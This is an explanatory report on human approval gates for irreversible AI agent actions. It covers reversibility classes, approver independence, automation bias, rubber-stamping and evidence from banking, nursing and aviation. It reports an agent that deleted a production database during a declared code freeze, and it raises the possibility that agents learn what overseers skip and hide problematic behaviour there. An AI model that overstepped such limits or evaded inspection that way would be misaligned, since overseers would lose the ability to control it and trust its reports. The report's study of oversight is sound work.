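# Human oversight of irreversible AI decisions: must an independent human own the decision?

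## What does the rule require, and of which actions?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the practice of having people monitor, check, interrupt or override an automated system. One of its most common forms is an approval step, in which the system stops before an action that is irreversible or that outsiders will rely on until a person approves it. Laws, company policies and AI products all contain versions of this step, and most require only that the approver be a person. A stricter version requires approval from a human who is independent of the AI system and owns the decision. It applies before any action that is irreversible, affects safety or is one that outsiders rely on.

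The rule matters most for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. A chatbot, by contrast, answers questions and leaves any action to the person. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes the company's own products moving within a couple of years from question-and-answer chat to executing code, managing files and completing tasks across several applications. Systems can be agents to different degrees. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) contrasts a classifier that scores an application for a human decider with a procurement agent that reads invoices, matches them and raises exceptions with no approval in between. Nothing happens with the classifier's score until the person decides, but the procurement agent will wait for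 a person only if someone adds an approval gate, a point where the system stops and cannot continue until someone says yes.

### Approving, supervising and setting limits

People use "human in the loop" for arrangements in which the human decides at different points. A person may approve each action before the agent takes it, watch the agent work with the power to stop it, or set limits in advance on what the agent may do and then let it run. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a framework for AI in software security, gives five levels of autonomy, from manual work to full autonomy. At the middle level, a person approves each action. At the next level up, a person sets limits in advance, then supervises the agent and can veto what it does. Ghanem thinks most disputes about human oversight are really about which of these two levels people mean. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's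 *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) also has separate principles for least privilege, interruptibility and human oversight.

Whether oversight can prevent an irreversible action depends mostly on timing. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Data & Society, 2026) treats auditing as an oversight practice alongside monitoring and steering, but an audit after the fact can only establish what an agent did, not undo it. Supervision works only if the supervisor can notice and react before the effect becomes final, and a bulk deletion can finish in seconds. Shi and DiFranzo similarly point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) that a checkpoint that appears after the payment or message has gone out records consent too late.

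Limits set in advance do work at machine speed, but the person who sets them decides on a class of actions and never sees the particular one. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) describes a version for military agents in which every tool call gets an irreversibility score between 0 and 1. The agent keeps a running total, and when the total reaches a fixed budget, it must pause until a human authorizes it again. Limits can also be combined with human approval. In the approval gate described in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026), software first blocks a list of forbidden actions, then allows low-risk actions, and sends the rest to a human, so whoever writes those lists has already made a good part of the decision.

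The strict rule also requires the person who approves an action to own that decision. A decision owner is the named person who can refuse the action, has what is needed to judge it, and answers for the result. Someone who can judge the action but not refuse it is an adviser, and someone who answers for the result without the time or knowledge to judge the action is there to take the blame. Ghanem separates approval from ownership. An operator would approve hard-to-reverse actions one by one, while an accountable owner further up would set policy, accept the remaining risk and answer for outcomes at every level of autonomy. On that view, people must own the specification, the accountability and the power to halt, none of which requires them to approve individual actions.

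### Reversibility is a matter of degree

An action is irreversible if its effects can't be undone, or if undoing them would be far more burdensome than waiting would have been. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course mid-task, counts an action as irreversible when no compensation exists or when the burden of compensating is "prohibitive". Both definitions require judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as "far more burdensome" or "prohibitive".

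The most detailed scale comes from Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?* It has five classes:

- R0: the action changes nothing outside.
- R1: the earlier state can come back exactly.
- R2: a known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost.
- R3: recovery needs a human, an outside process or open-ended effort.
- R4: nobody can recall the consequence or compensate for it.

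Exact restoration requires that a full record of the prior state exists, that the actor can already write it back without anyone else's help, and that no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Disclosure always fails the last condition. For example, deleting a sent message removes a copy, but the reader still knows what it said.

So an action's class depends on the circumstances, and the command's name is a poor guide to it. In 2025 an agent on a coding platform deleted a live production database during a declared code freeze, and the data was recovered from a platform snapshot. In Ghanem's reading, the boundary that mattered was reversibility, not the instruction the agent had been given. Having a saved copy also does not guarantee that an action can be undone without further loss. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a whole file after a second writer had edited it,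 they erased the second writer's work in all eight test cases.

Actions differ in how hard they are to undo, how long people have before the effect becomes permanent, and who is affected. The person affected is often not the one who gave the agent its task. Shi and DiFranzo mention a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. That passenger may get no notice and have no way to get the mistake corrected. The table sorts six actions by these three differences. The ratings in its last column are this report's own, made by applying Waghmare and Sufi's definitions.

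| Action | Cost of undoing | Time before the effect is fixed | Who bears it | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a scratch file | Almost nothing with a saved copy | Until someone else edits or uses the file | The user | R1 with a copy |
| Paying an invoice | A refund, if the payee cooperates | Until the payment settles | The payer | R2, or worse if the payee refuses |
| Deleting production records | A restore from backup; without one, perhaps no price is enough | As long as a backup lasts | The company and the people in the records | R1 to R4, depending on the backup |
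| Emailing a customer | A correction, which the customer may or may not read | Until delivery | The customer and the sender | R4 |
| Publishing a safety result | A retraction, which reaches only some readers | Until the first readers copy it or act on it | Anyone who relies on the result | R4 |
| Firing a weapon | No undoing is possible | None after release | The people it hits | R4 |

The scale puts an email to a customer in the same class as a weapon release because it measures whether people can take an action back, not how bad the action is. Waghmare and Sufi state that they do not use reversibility as a replacement for severity. The rule therefore names two further kinds of action. A safety-bearing action can cause serious harm if it is wrong, or removes a protection against such harm. Switching off an alarm is safety-bearing even though anyone can switch it on again. An external-trust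 action is one that outsiders rely on, such as publishing, signing, sending in someone's name or changing shared code. A programmer can revert a change to shared code, but not the work that others have since built on it.

Taken literally, though, the rule covers many actions. Waghmare and Sufi catalogued 536 tools that agents can call and labelled 115 (21.5%) R4. These labels are uncertain. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, only 75 ratings matched the draft catalogue and 67 were more severe. A workable rule probably needs to set a minimum level of consequence as well as test for reversibility. Ghanem uses five criteria (consequence, reversibility, time pressure, the availability of an independent check, and exposure to attackers) and ranks reversibility first because it "converts an error into a cost".

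### An invented example: 40,000 customer records

In a hypothetical case, a company uses an AI agent to tidy its customer database. The agent sends an operations manager a request to delete 40,000 customer records, with a summary that lists them all as duplicates. But 300 of them belong to separate people, such as a father and son with the same name at the same address. There is no backup, so if the manager approves, those 300 records are permanently lost, and the company may find out only when the customers call.

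The primary artifact is the thing being decided on, such as a command, a code change, a case file or a raw record. Here it is the delete command and the records it would remove, each beside the record it supposedly duplicates. The summary doesn't count because it only describes them. The manager cannot read all 40,000 pairs, but she can check a random sample. Only 0.75% of the records are wrong, so a sample of 100 has a 47% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 400 has about a 5% chance.

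She has to draw the sample herself, from the whole set. Even if the first 50 rows the agent displays are genuine, she may learn nothing from them about the other 39,950. Ghanem and Al-Bander make this distinction for audit evidence, separating whether anyone could have altered a record from how much the record covers. They would have every important record carry a statement of whether the observation finished, which population it came from and what it left out.

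### Independence of role, interest and information

A decider is independent if they did not propose the action, do not gain from its approval, and do not depend on the proposer's account of it. These three conditions are independence of role, interest and information. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) makes a similar distinction between managerial, financial and technical independence for teams that check critical software. The categories match only loosely, because technical independence requires checkers both to stay out of the development work and to form their own understanding of the problem without influence from the developers. Only the second requirement corresponds to independence of information.

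In many approval steps, the approver lacks independence in both role and interest. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents ask their own users for approval, which makes the same person both customer and overseer. That person set the task and wants it finished. Mitchell and her co-authors recommend that nobody who benefits from an output should oversee it.

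Suppose the operations manager meets that standard. She did not commission the clean-up, and a smaller database earns her nothing. An organisation chart and a pay slip can establish both facts, but they can't show what information she has in front of her. If she reads only the summary, every fact she weighs came from the agent. Even without any deceit, the agent could not have listed the 300 separate customers if it had failed to notice them. Shi and DiFranzo describe two mechanisms. A short result can hide the decisive step, and the system that acted may also generate the explanation and the statement of confidence that justify the action.

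Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor and the audited system share, and how far anyone could have tampered with the evidence. They use the lowest of these grades as the overall grade. An agent's own narrative gets 0 as evidence, so an audit based on that narrative gets 0 overall, even if a regulator appointed the auditor. Their scheme is for audits, and they support the choice of the lowest grade more by argument than by measurement, but the same reasoning applies to approvals, because an approver's independence does not make up for one-sided evidence.

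A formula that Ghanem uses for software makes the loss visible. Let *b* be the chance, in a given situation, that the agent proposes something wrong, and *t* the chance that the reviewer would miss the error. Over all situations, the share of decisions in which an error gets through is

P(escape) = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

where E is an average and Cov, the covariance, is positive when the agent tends to err in the same situations in which the reviewer tends to miss errors. With invented figures: if the agent is wrong once in 100 proposals, and the reviewer misses one error in ten for unrelated reasons, one proposal in 1,000 is wrong and goes through. If the reviewer relies on a summary that leaves out exactly what the agent overlooked, the figure can rise to one in 100, and the review has achieved nothing.

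Access to the records may not be enough either. Ghanem hypothesizes that people who read the machine's verdict before forming their own view lose independence just because they read it first, a claim that experiments could refute.

### Rubber-stamping and automation bias

Rubber-stamping is approving without an examination that could have led to refusal. The manager who clicks yes after three seconds is rubber-stamping. The manager who spends ten minutes on the summary is too, at least with regard to the 300 customers, because even a careful reading of it would not have revealed them.

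Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. The manager shows this bias if she opens the records, sees two different dates of birth and approves anyway because the agent is usually right. She does not show it if she carefully reads only the summary, because she then has no contrary evidence to ignore. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as requests for approval repeat. The manager might open the records for her first request of the day but not for her fortieth.

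A reviewer's performance is measured by the detection rate, the share of wrong or dangerous proposals that the reviewer stops. The approval rate can't replace it, because an attentive reviewer of a reliable agent and an inattentive reviewer of an unreliable one can both approve many requests in a row.

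## What are the arguments for an independent human decider?

Four main arguments support having an independent human decide whether an AI takes an irreversible action. Waiting before acting keeps options open, a second checker may catch what the first missed, someone should answer for the result, and the people affected may have a claim to a human decision. These arguments support somewhat different rules. An automatic delay might be enough to keep options open, while a human less accurate than the machine could still satisfy the claim to a human decision.

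### Waiting keeps options open

The argument from irreversibility comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that planners who expect to learn more should be more reluctant to develop wilderness than planners who ignore that prospect. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with two periods. In the first, a planner either develops a piece of land permanently or preserves it, which leaves her free to develop it later. At the start of the second, she learns what each use is worth.

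If she ignores the chance to learn, she picks the use with the better average value. If she waits, she can pick the better use once she knows the values. The gain from waiting is

option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

where E is an average over everything she might learn. The average of the better outcomes is never lower than the better of the two averages, so the option value is never negative. This holds even for a planner who has no dislike of risk.

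The operations manager with the 40,000 customer records faces the same kind of choice. Suppose a deletion is worth $10,000 to her company if the records are duplicates and costs it $500,000 if they are not, and there is a 1% chance they are not. Deleting at once is worth $4,900 on average ($9,900 minus $5,000). If she could first find out for certain, she would delete only when it was safe, which is worth $9,900 on average. The option to wait is therefore worth $5,000 per request, minus the cost of the delay.

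Fisher stresses that postponing has value only because the decider learns something by waiting. An approval gate delays the decision but doesn't ensure that the decider learns anything. If the manager reads only the agent's summary, her option to postpone is worth little, even if she waits a week.

Real reviewers also learn imperfectly. Let *q* be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *B* the benefit if it is right. The reviewer has a detection rate of *d*, wrongly refuses a share *f* of the good actions, and costs *c* per review. If the company approves everything, it gets (1−*q*)·*B* − *q*·*L* per request on average. With review, it gets (1−*f*)·(1−*q*)·*B* − (1−*d*)·*q*·*L* − *c*. The second amount is larger when

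*d*·*q*·*L* > *f*·(1−*q*)·*B* + *c*

The left side is the loss that review prevents, and the right side is the value of the good actions it blocks plus the cost of the review. A free reviewer who never made a mistake would save *q*·*L*, the 5,000 from the example above.

The table shows how much review saves before costs when *q* is 1%. The two lower detection rates come from research covered in "What do people do when an AI agent asks for approval?".

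| Detection rate | Saved per request if *L* = 500,000 | Saved per request if *L* = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000 | 50 |
| 13.6% | 680 | 6.80 |
| 5% | 250 | 2.50 |

Suppose the reviewer wrongly refuses 2% of good requests and each review uses 50 dollars of her time. With *B* at 10,000, the right side is 248. At the larger loss, the 13.6% reviewer is worth 432 dollars per request after costs, and the 5% reviewer is worth 2 dollars. At the smaller loss, neither saves enough to cover the cost of her time, and even a perfect reviewer would only just cover it. So this argument supports reviewing a few very costly actions and counts against requiring approval for every small one.

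The main objection is that delay can be irreversible too. In discussing cost-benefit analysis, the OECD points out that the cost of a policy may be as impossible to recover as the benefit it puts at risk, as when money is spent on equipment with only one use. An AI agent might ask to disconnect a server while an intruder is copying data from it. If approval comes after the data has left, the company has permanently lost the benefit of disconnecting, so a late approval counts as a wrong refusal. With *B* also at 500,000, refusing or delaying just 2% of good requests costs an average of 9,900 per request, far more than the 680 that the better reviewer saves. In such cases, irreversibility is a reason to let the agent act.

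The argument doesn't depend on the decider being human, either. Any check that yields new, relevant information during the pause has the same value. The section "When should an automated check or a fixed limit take the human's place?" discusses whether machines check better.

### A second checker with different blind spots

The case for independence is mostly about errors. Let *p*₁ be the chance that a first check misses an error, *p*₂ the chance that the human misses it, and *r* the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss it is

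*p*₁·*p*₂ + *r*·√(*p*₁(1−*p*₁)·*p*₂(1−*p*₂))

The first term is the result when the misses are unrelated, and the second is their covariance. The formula therefore has the same structure as Ghanem's formula for escaped errors.

Suppose the agent's own tests miss 10% of errors and the reviewer misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, 2% of errors get past both. At a correlation of 0.5, 8% do. The reviewer still catches 80% of all errors, but only 20% of those the tests miss, which are the only ones she is needed for. At a correlation of about 0.67, she catches none of those. A less careful reviewer can be more useful if her misses are unrelated to those of the tests. Even if she misses half of all errors, only 5% get past both.

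This affects the calculation of whether review is worthwhile. If the reviewer only sees proposals that have passed the tests, *d* is her detection rate for errors the tests missed. A trial with randomly chosen errors could greatly overstate *d*.

A human may miss different errors than an agent does. The manager, for example, may know that two people with the same name and address are father and son, which no field in the database records. But several habits make human and agent misses more alike. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who supervise coding agents and assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests, which are small automated checks of single functions. A developer who does this misses whatever the tests miss. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes how judges, law students and laypeople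 in simulated court decisions gave more weight to risk, relative to other considerations, when they saw a risk score. People often shift their attention like this without noticing, so a reviewer may well neglect the same things as the algorithm.

Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility that agents could learn what overseers are unlikely to inspect and keep problematic behaviour there. Training would then raise the correlation even if reviewers were careful. They do not present this as an established pattern.

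A reviewer's errors are not independent just because she is human. A person who works from the agent's summary may add less than a second program that reads the records, and a company can't tell whether this is so from an organisation chart. To find out, it would have to give both checkers the same known errors and count the ones they both miss.

### Someone has to answer for the result

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they could control. An ordinary machine's operating manual describes what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible for the results of normal use and the manufacturer for defects. This division fails for machines that learn while they operate, because nobody can predict what they will do in a given case. Matthias imagines a self-adjusting lift that leaves an executive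 waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a business meeting and a lot of money is lost. He calls cases like this, where nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible, the responsibility gap.

Matthias considers closing this gap by naming a human decider for a system that diagnoses lung cancer, but dismisses the idea in a footnote. The system was meant for places without an experienced pathologist, and he argues that if every machine could have an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. This argument is less convincing against an approval gate that covers only irreversible actions. The operations manager only has to check one deletion, not redo the agent's work on the whole database, so the agent still saves her most of the labour. But Matthias also thinks people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do, and this does apply to her. If the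 agent has compared 40,000 pairs of records and she has read one paragraph about them, she is not in control of the deletion.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to say what control would take. "Meaningful human control" is a term from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it means that humans, and not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use force and morally responsible for them. They propose two necessary conditions:

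- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

They illustrate the tracking condition with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It gave good results but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An agent that finds duplicates by name and address makes the same sort of mistake when it treats the father and son as duplicates.

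Tracing requires the same person to have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Something similar could easily happen with the customer database. The engineers know that the agent compares only names and addresses, but consider the deletion the manager's decision. The manager accepts that the decision is hers, but believes that the agent also compares dates of birth. Nobody meets the tracing condition, even though a named human has to approve the deletion.

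However, they reject the view that a human must always decide shortly before each attack, because people can also exercise control from a distance, through design, training and procedures. Having a person involved just before the attack is also not enough for control if that person only pushes a button whenever a light goes on. Their theory supports having an owner who understands the system, but it doesn't specify when that owner has to decide.

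A named decider can make accountability worse. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) analysed several high-profile accidents involving automated systems, and their media coverage, and described how responsibility can fall on a person who had limited control over the system's actions. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

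Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief himself had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers did investigate badly, but their superiors had chosen to give them that system.

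Companies could create the same problem with sign-off rules. According to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, Amazon has reportedly said that junior and mid-level software engineers must get a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. The senior engineers could become real owners of those changes or just the people to blame for them, depending on how many changes each has to review, how long they get, and what happens to them if they say no.

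In principle, the definition of a decision owner already meets Elish's objection, because it requires the power to refuse and the means to judge. But an organisation can put a name on a form much more easily than it can give that person time and access to the records. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest how to divide responsibility when this goes wrong. A pilot has a duty to check before a flight whether the cockpit systems will let him do what he ought to, and the designers have a duty to make that check possible. If he could not have discovered the problem, responsibility moves back to the designers. By the same reasoning, a manager who could have opened the records and chose not to is responsible for the lost customers. If the approval screen showed her only the summary and she had no other way to reach the records, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the screen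 and whoever decided her approval was enough.

### A claim to a human decision

Some people think it is wrong for a machine to make certain decisions, however good the machine is. In the debate about weapons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute to the Holy See, among others, the view that a machine should not control whether a human being lives or dies. Green describes a less absolute version for government. Judges, teachers and social workers apply general policies to particular people, and an algorithm that follows predetermined rules cannot adapt to a case its designers did not foresee. He draws on Binns, who argues that justice for individuals requires human judgement when a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis. He also cites research in which people saw algorithmic decisions as less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and found it dehumanizing to be evaluated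 by an algorithm.

Unlike the other arguments, this one can hold even if evidence shows that the human makes more mistakes. One objection is that those mistakes harm other people. Suppose an algorithm would wrongly decide 4% of 10,000 benefit claims and caseworkers would wrongly decide 6%. Using caseworkers would then produce 200 more wrong decisions. Some of those claimants would go without money they need, and it would be hard to persuade them that they had been treated with more respect. Human discretion can also be unfair. Green reports that judges in several US jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and that judges often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same score. He accepts, citing Huq, that a general right to a human decision may be inadvisable.

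This objection is strongest when a decision depends on a fact that the machine establishes more reliably than a person, such as whether someone's income is below a limit. It is much weaker when the decision is about what would be fair in someone's circumstances, because people may not agree on what counts as an error, and without that agreement there is no error rate to compare.

One compromise is to let the machine decide and give anyone who objects a human review afterwards. Green argues that this puts the burden of seeking review on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to ask for it, and that a remedy can be slow. If the action is irreversible, a later review can't restore what they lost. So people who have a claim to a human decision about an irreversible action need that decision before the action is taken.

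Rubber-stamping does not satisfy the claim either. A caseworker who clicks yes without reading the file has given the claimant no consideration, and a letter saying a human made the decision also misleads the claimant. The argument also covers only a small part of what AI agents do. A company owes its customers accurate records, but it is hard to see why it would owe them a human decision about each duplicate row.

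### Green's case against oversight mandates

Green challenges the assumption, shared by most of these arguments, that the human can do what the rule requires. He surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills and official guidance. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input. In his reading, the vast majority of research suggests that people cannot reliably provide any of these forms of oversight. Automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. People often override correct algorithmic recommendations and follow incorrect ones. Explanations do not reliably help and can increase people's trust in incorrect recommendations.

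He also gives a reason to expect this. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to recognise when it is wrong. That can be harder than making the prediction themselves.

Green's second criticism is that these policies help justify the use of flawed systems. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. As Green points out, the score is useful only if it can change sentences, in which case the court's original doubts still apply. Austria's employment service similarly praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it merely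 a second opinion.

The inequality from the first argument shows how this can happen even when review pays. Suppose a correct deletion is worth only 1,000 dollars to the company and the other figures stay the same. A reviewer who detects 13.6% of errors saves 680 dollars per request at a cost of about 70, so review looks well worth the money. But the company still loses an average of about 3,400 dollars per request, and would do much better to forbid the deletions. Having a reviewer may also lead the company to accept a worse agent. If the agent's error rate rises from 1% to 1.16%, the extra errors cancel the benefit of review, even before counting its cost.

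Green proposes that agencies bear the burden of proof, with the default assumption that human oversight does not work. He does not want algorithms to run without humans. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable, given how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, and show that people can oversee it. Developers would first run experiments with laypeople and then lab tests with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring the results after adoption. The public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments cannot use without the council's approval. When Green wrote, he had found no policy that required testing people and algorithms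 together before deployment.

One reply is that better design can fix oversight. Mitchell and colleagues cite Green and share his doubts about current practice, but they want developers and employers to redesign the work around what overseers can manage. Green calls the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question and mentions that it can help to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. But he thinks better oversight would make it harder to object to systems that are unjust even when they are accurate, such as facial recognition used for police surveillance. This is a serious concern for governments, but it matters less for a company that deletes duplicate records, because hardly anyone objects to that task.

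Another reply is that much of Green's evidence concerns predictions. A judge cannot look up whether a defendant will be arrested next year, but the operations manager can look up two dates of birth. When checking is easier than doing the task, reviewers may perform better than his survey suggests. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But a person can also check a facial recognition match, and police in London judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Reviewers probably do better when they can check the answer, but they still have to check it.

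Critics might also say that the burden of proof prolongs harm, since people continue to suffer from bad human decisions while an agency gathers evidence about a better algorithm. Green answers that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still pursue other reforms. He also accepts leaving decisions mainly to an algorithm when it is trustworthy and the decisions need little discretion, and warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. His burden of proof therefore applies to the approval step as well as to the algorithm. At the operations manager's company, this would mean testing reviewers on realistic deletion requests, some containing known errors, before anyone relies on their approval. The reviewers would have the time and records available on an ordinary working day, and the company would count how many of the errors they stop.

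## Has separating the doer from the checker worked elsewhere?

Banks, armed forces, engineering companies and hospitals split dangerous tasks between two people long before AI agents existed. Researchers have rarely measured whether this prevents errors. Those who tested it in a flight simulator and on the wards of a children's hospital found no measurable benefit from requiring a second person.

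### How older fields divide the work

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone. Banks use a version called maker-checker for payments. One employee, the maker, enters a payment, and the system holds it until another, the checker, releases it, so a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons has the same purpose. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, describes it as keeping at least two people present wherever a single insider could cause a catastrophe, and says Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person version. The American military also expects each of the two to be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step.

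Both rules are strongest against someone who acts alone in bad faith. They are weaker against honest mistakes, which can get past the checker without any collusion. If the maker copies the wrong account number from a customer's letter, and the checker compares the payment only with the maker's notes, the money goes to a stranger even though both followed the procedure.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, separates the people who build such a system from those who assess whether it is safe. The higher the stakes, the more independent the assessor must be. An independent person is enough at the lowest of the standard's four safety levels, but the assessor must come from an independent organisation at the highest. Assessors examine the design and test results at set stages, but they do not approve each emergency shutdown the system later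 carries out.

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in 2003, killing its seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent technical authority, which alone could grant waivers of the shuttle's technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Board member Stephen Turcotte said "the programme should not be deciding its own margins," according to Warwick in Flightglobal.

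US bank regulators ask for something similar for the statistical models that banks use in business decisions. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. It keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Such a challenger closely resembles the strict rule's decision owner, but need not answer for the result.

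The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so a bank that lets an AI agent make payments has to work out suitable controls for itself.

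### Two people watching the same automation

*Automation bias and errors* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, reports a test of whether a second person protects against automation bias. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research. In the experiment, 48 students working alone and 48 pairs of students each flew four simulated flights. An automated aid told them when to respond to gauges and to points on a map. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events that needed a response and gave six wrong instructions.

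On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than people working alone on either measure. If the two members of a pair had erred independently at those rates, the pair would have missed only about 0.6 events and followed about 1.8 wrong instructions. EU law nevertheless relies on a two-person check for some biometric identification (discussed in "What do laws require of the human decider?").

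The experiment may understate what a good second person can do. The co-pilots were students, and they had 75 multiplication problems to work on while they watched the instruments. Skitka mentions a related simulation in which crews of pilots also made these errors, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

Telling participants that they must verify every directive did not significantly reduce errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to the screen. Training that explained automation bias reduced the number of wrong directives they followed to 2.59 on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But it had no effect on how many events they missed when the aid failed to announce them. In another of Skitka's experiments, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of six such events, while students who had only the instruments missed 0.18. Overlooking the 300 separate customers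 in the deletion example would be the same kind of error, because the agent never mentions them.

### When the second nurse already knows the answer

Many children's hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021), observers recorded how 298 nurses gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' medical records to find errors.

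The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. In 3,296 cases (92.5%), the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by announcing the dose she had calculated. Double-checking had no significant association with errors for these 3,563 doses. The odds ratio was 0.89, where 1 means no difference, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.21. That range is consistent with either a useful benefit or a small harm. The 36 independent checks are too few to show how well independent checking works.

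For the other 1,577 doses, nurses could choose whether to double-check, and they did so for 416. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those 416 than for the ones they didn't double-check. Perhaps a nurse who asks for a second check already has a doubt and tells her colleague where to look. But careful nurses may ask more often, and they might have made fewer errors anyway. Nobody assigned the checks at random, so the study cannot separate these explanations.

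Other research is inconclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies of varying quality, ten of them observational. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30% lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking, but also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that two checks lead to fewer errors than one. Most of the comparisons in that review did not establish whether nurses had checked independently, so they may have measured the effect of a second signature more than that of a second check.

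*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* describes a proper double-check, in which the second nurse compares the prepared dose with the original order and looks at her colleague's verification only after finishing her own. The operations manager could do the same by deciding which records in her sample are duplicates before she sees the agent's answer.

### Can a second checker weaken the first?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. One reason he gives is social shirking, in which people make less effort because they expect others to make up for it. In a passage reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, he points out that people, unlike backup parts in a machine,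 know that they have backup. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone.

How much this matters depends on how quickly effort falls. In Sagan's model, as Bunn describes it, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried a version in which each added guard instead lowers it by 15% of its current value. If each guard's effectiveness is *e* and guards fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* guards succeeds is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. This formula gives the following results for the two versions.

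| Number of guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% per added guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Bunn finds the gentler version more plausible, since many facilities employ large guard forces, but notes that no public data show how strong the effect is. For an approval step, the move from one checker to two matters most. If neither reduced their effort, two checkers would together be 94% effective. Even in Sagan's harsher version, they would be 84% effective. Each checker's effectiveness would have to fall from 75% to 50% before the second added nothing. Shirking alone is therefore a weak argument against a second checker. Correlated misses, described in the previous section, could do more damage.

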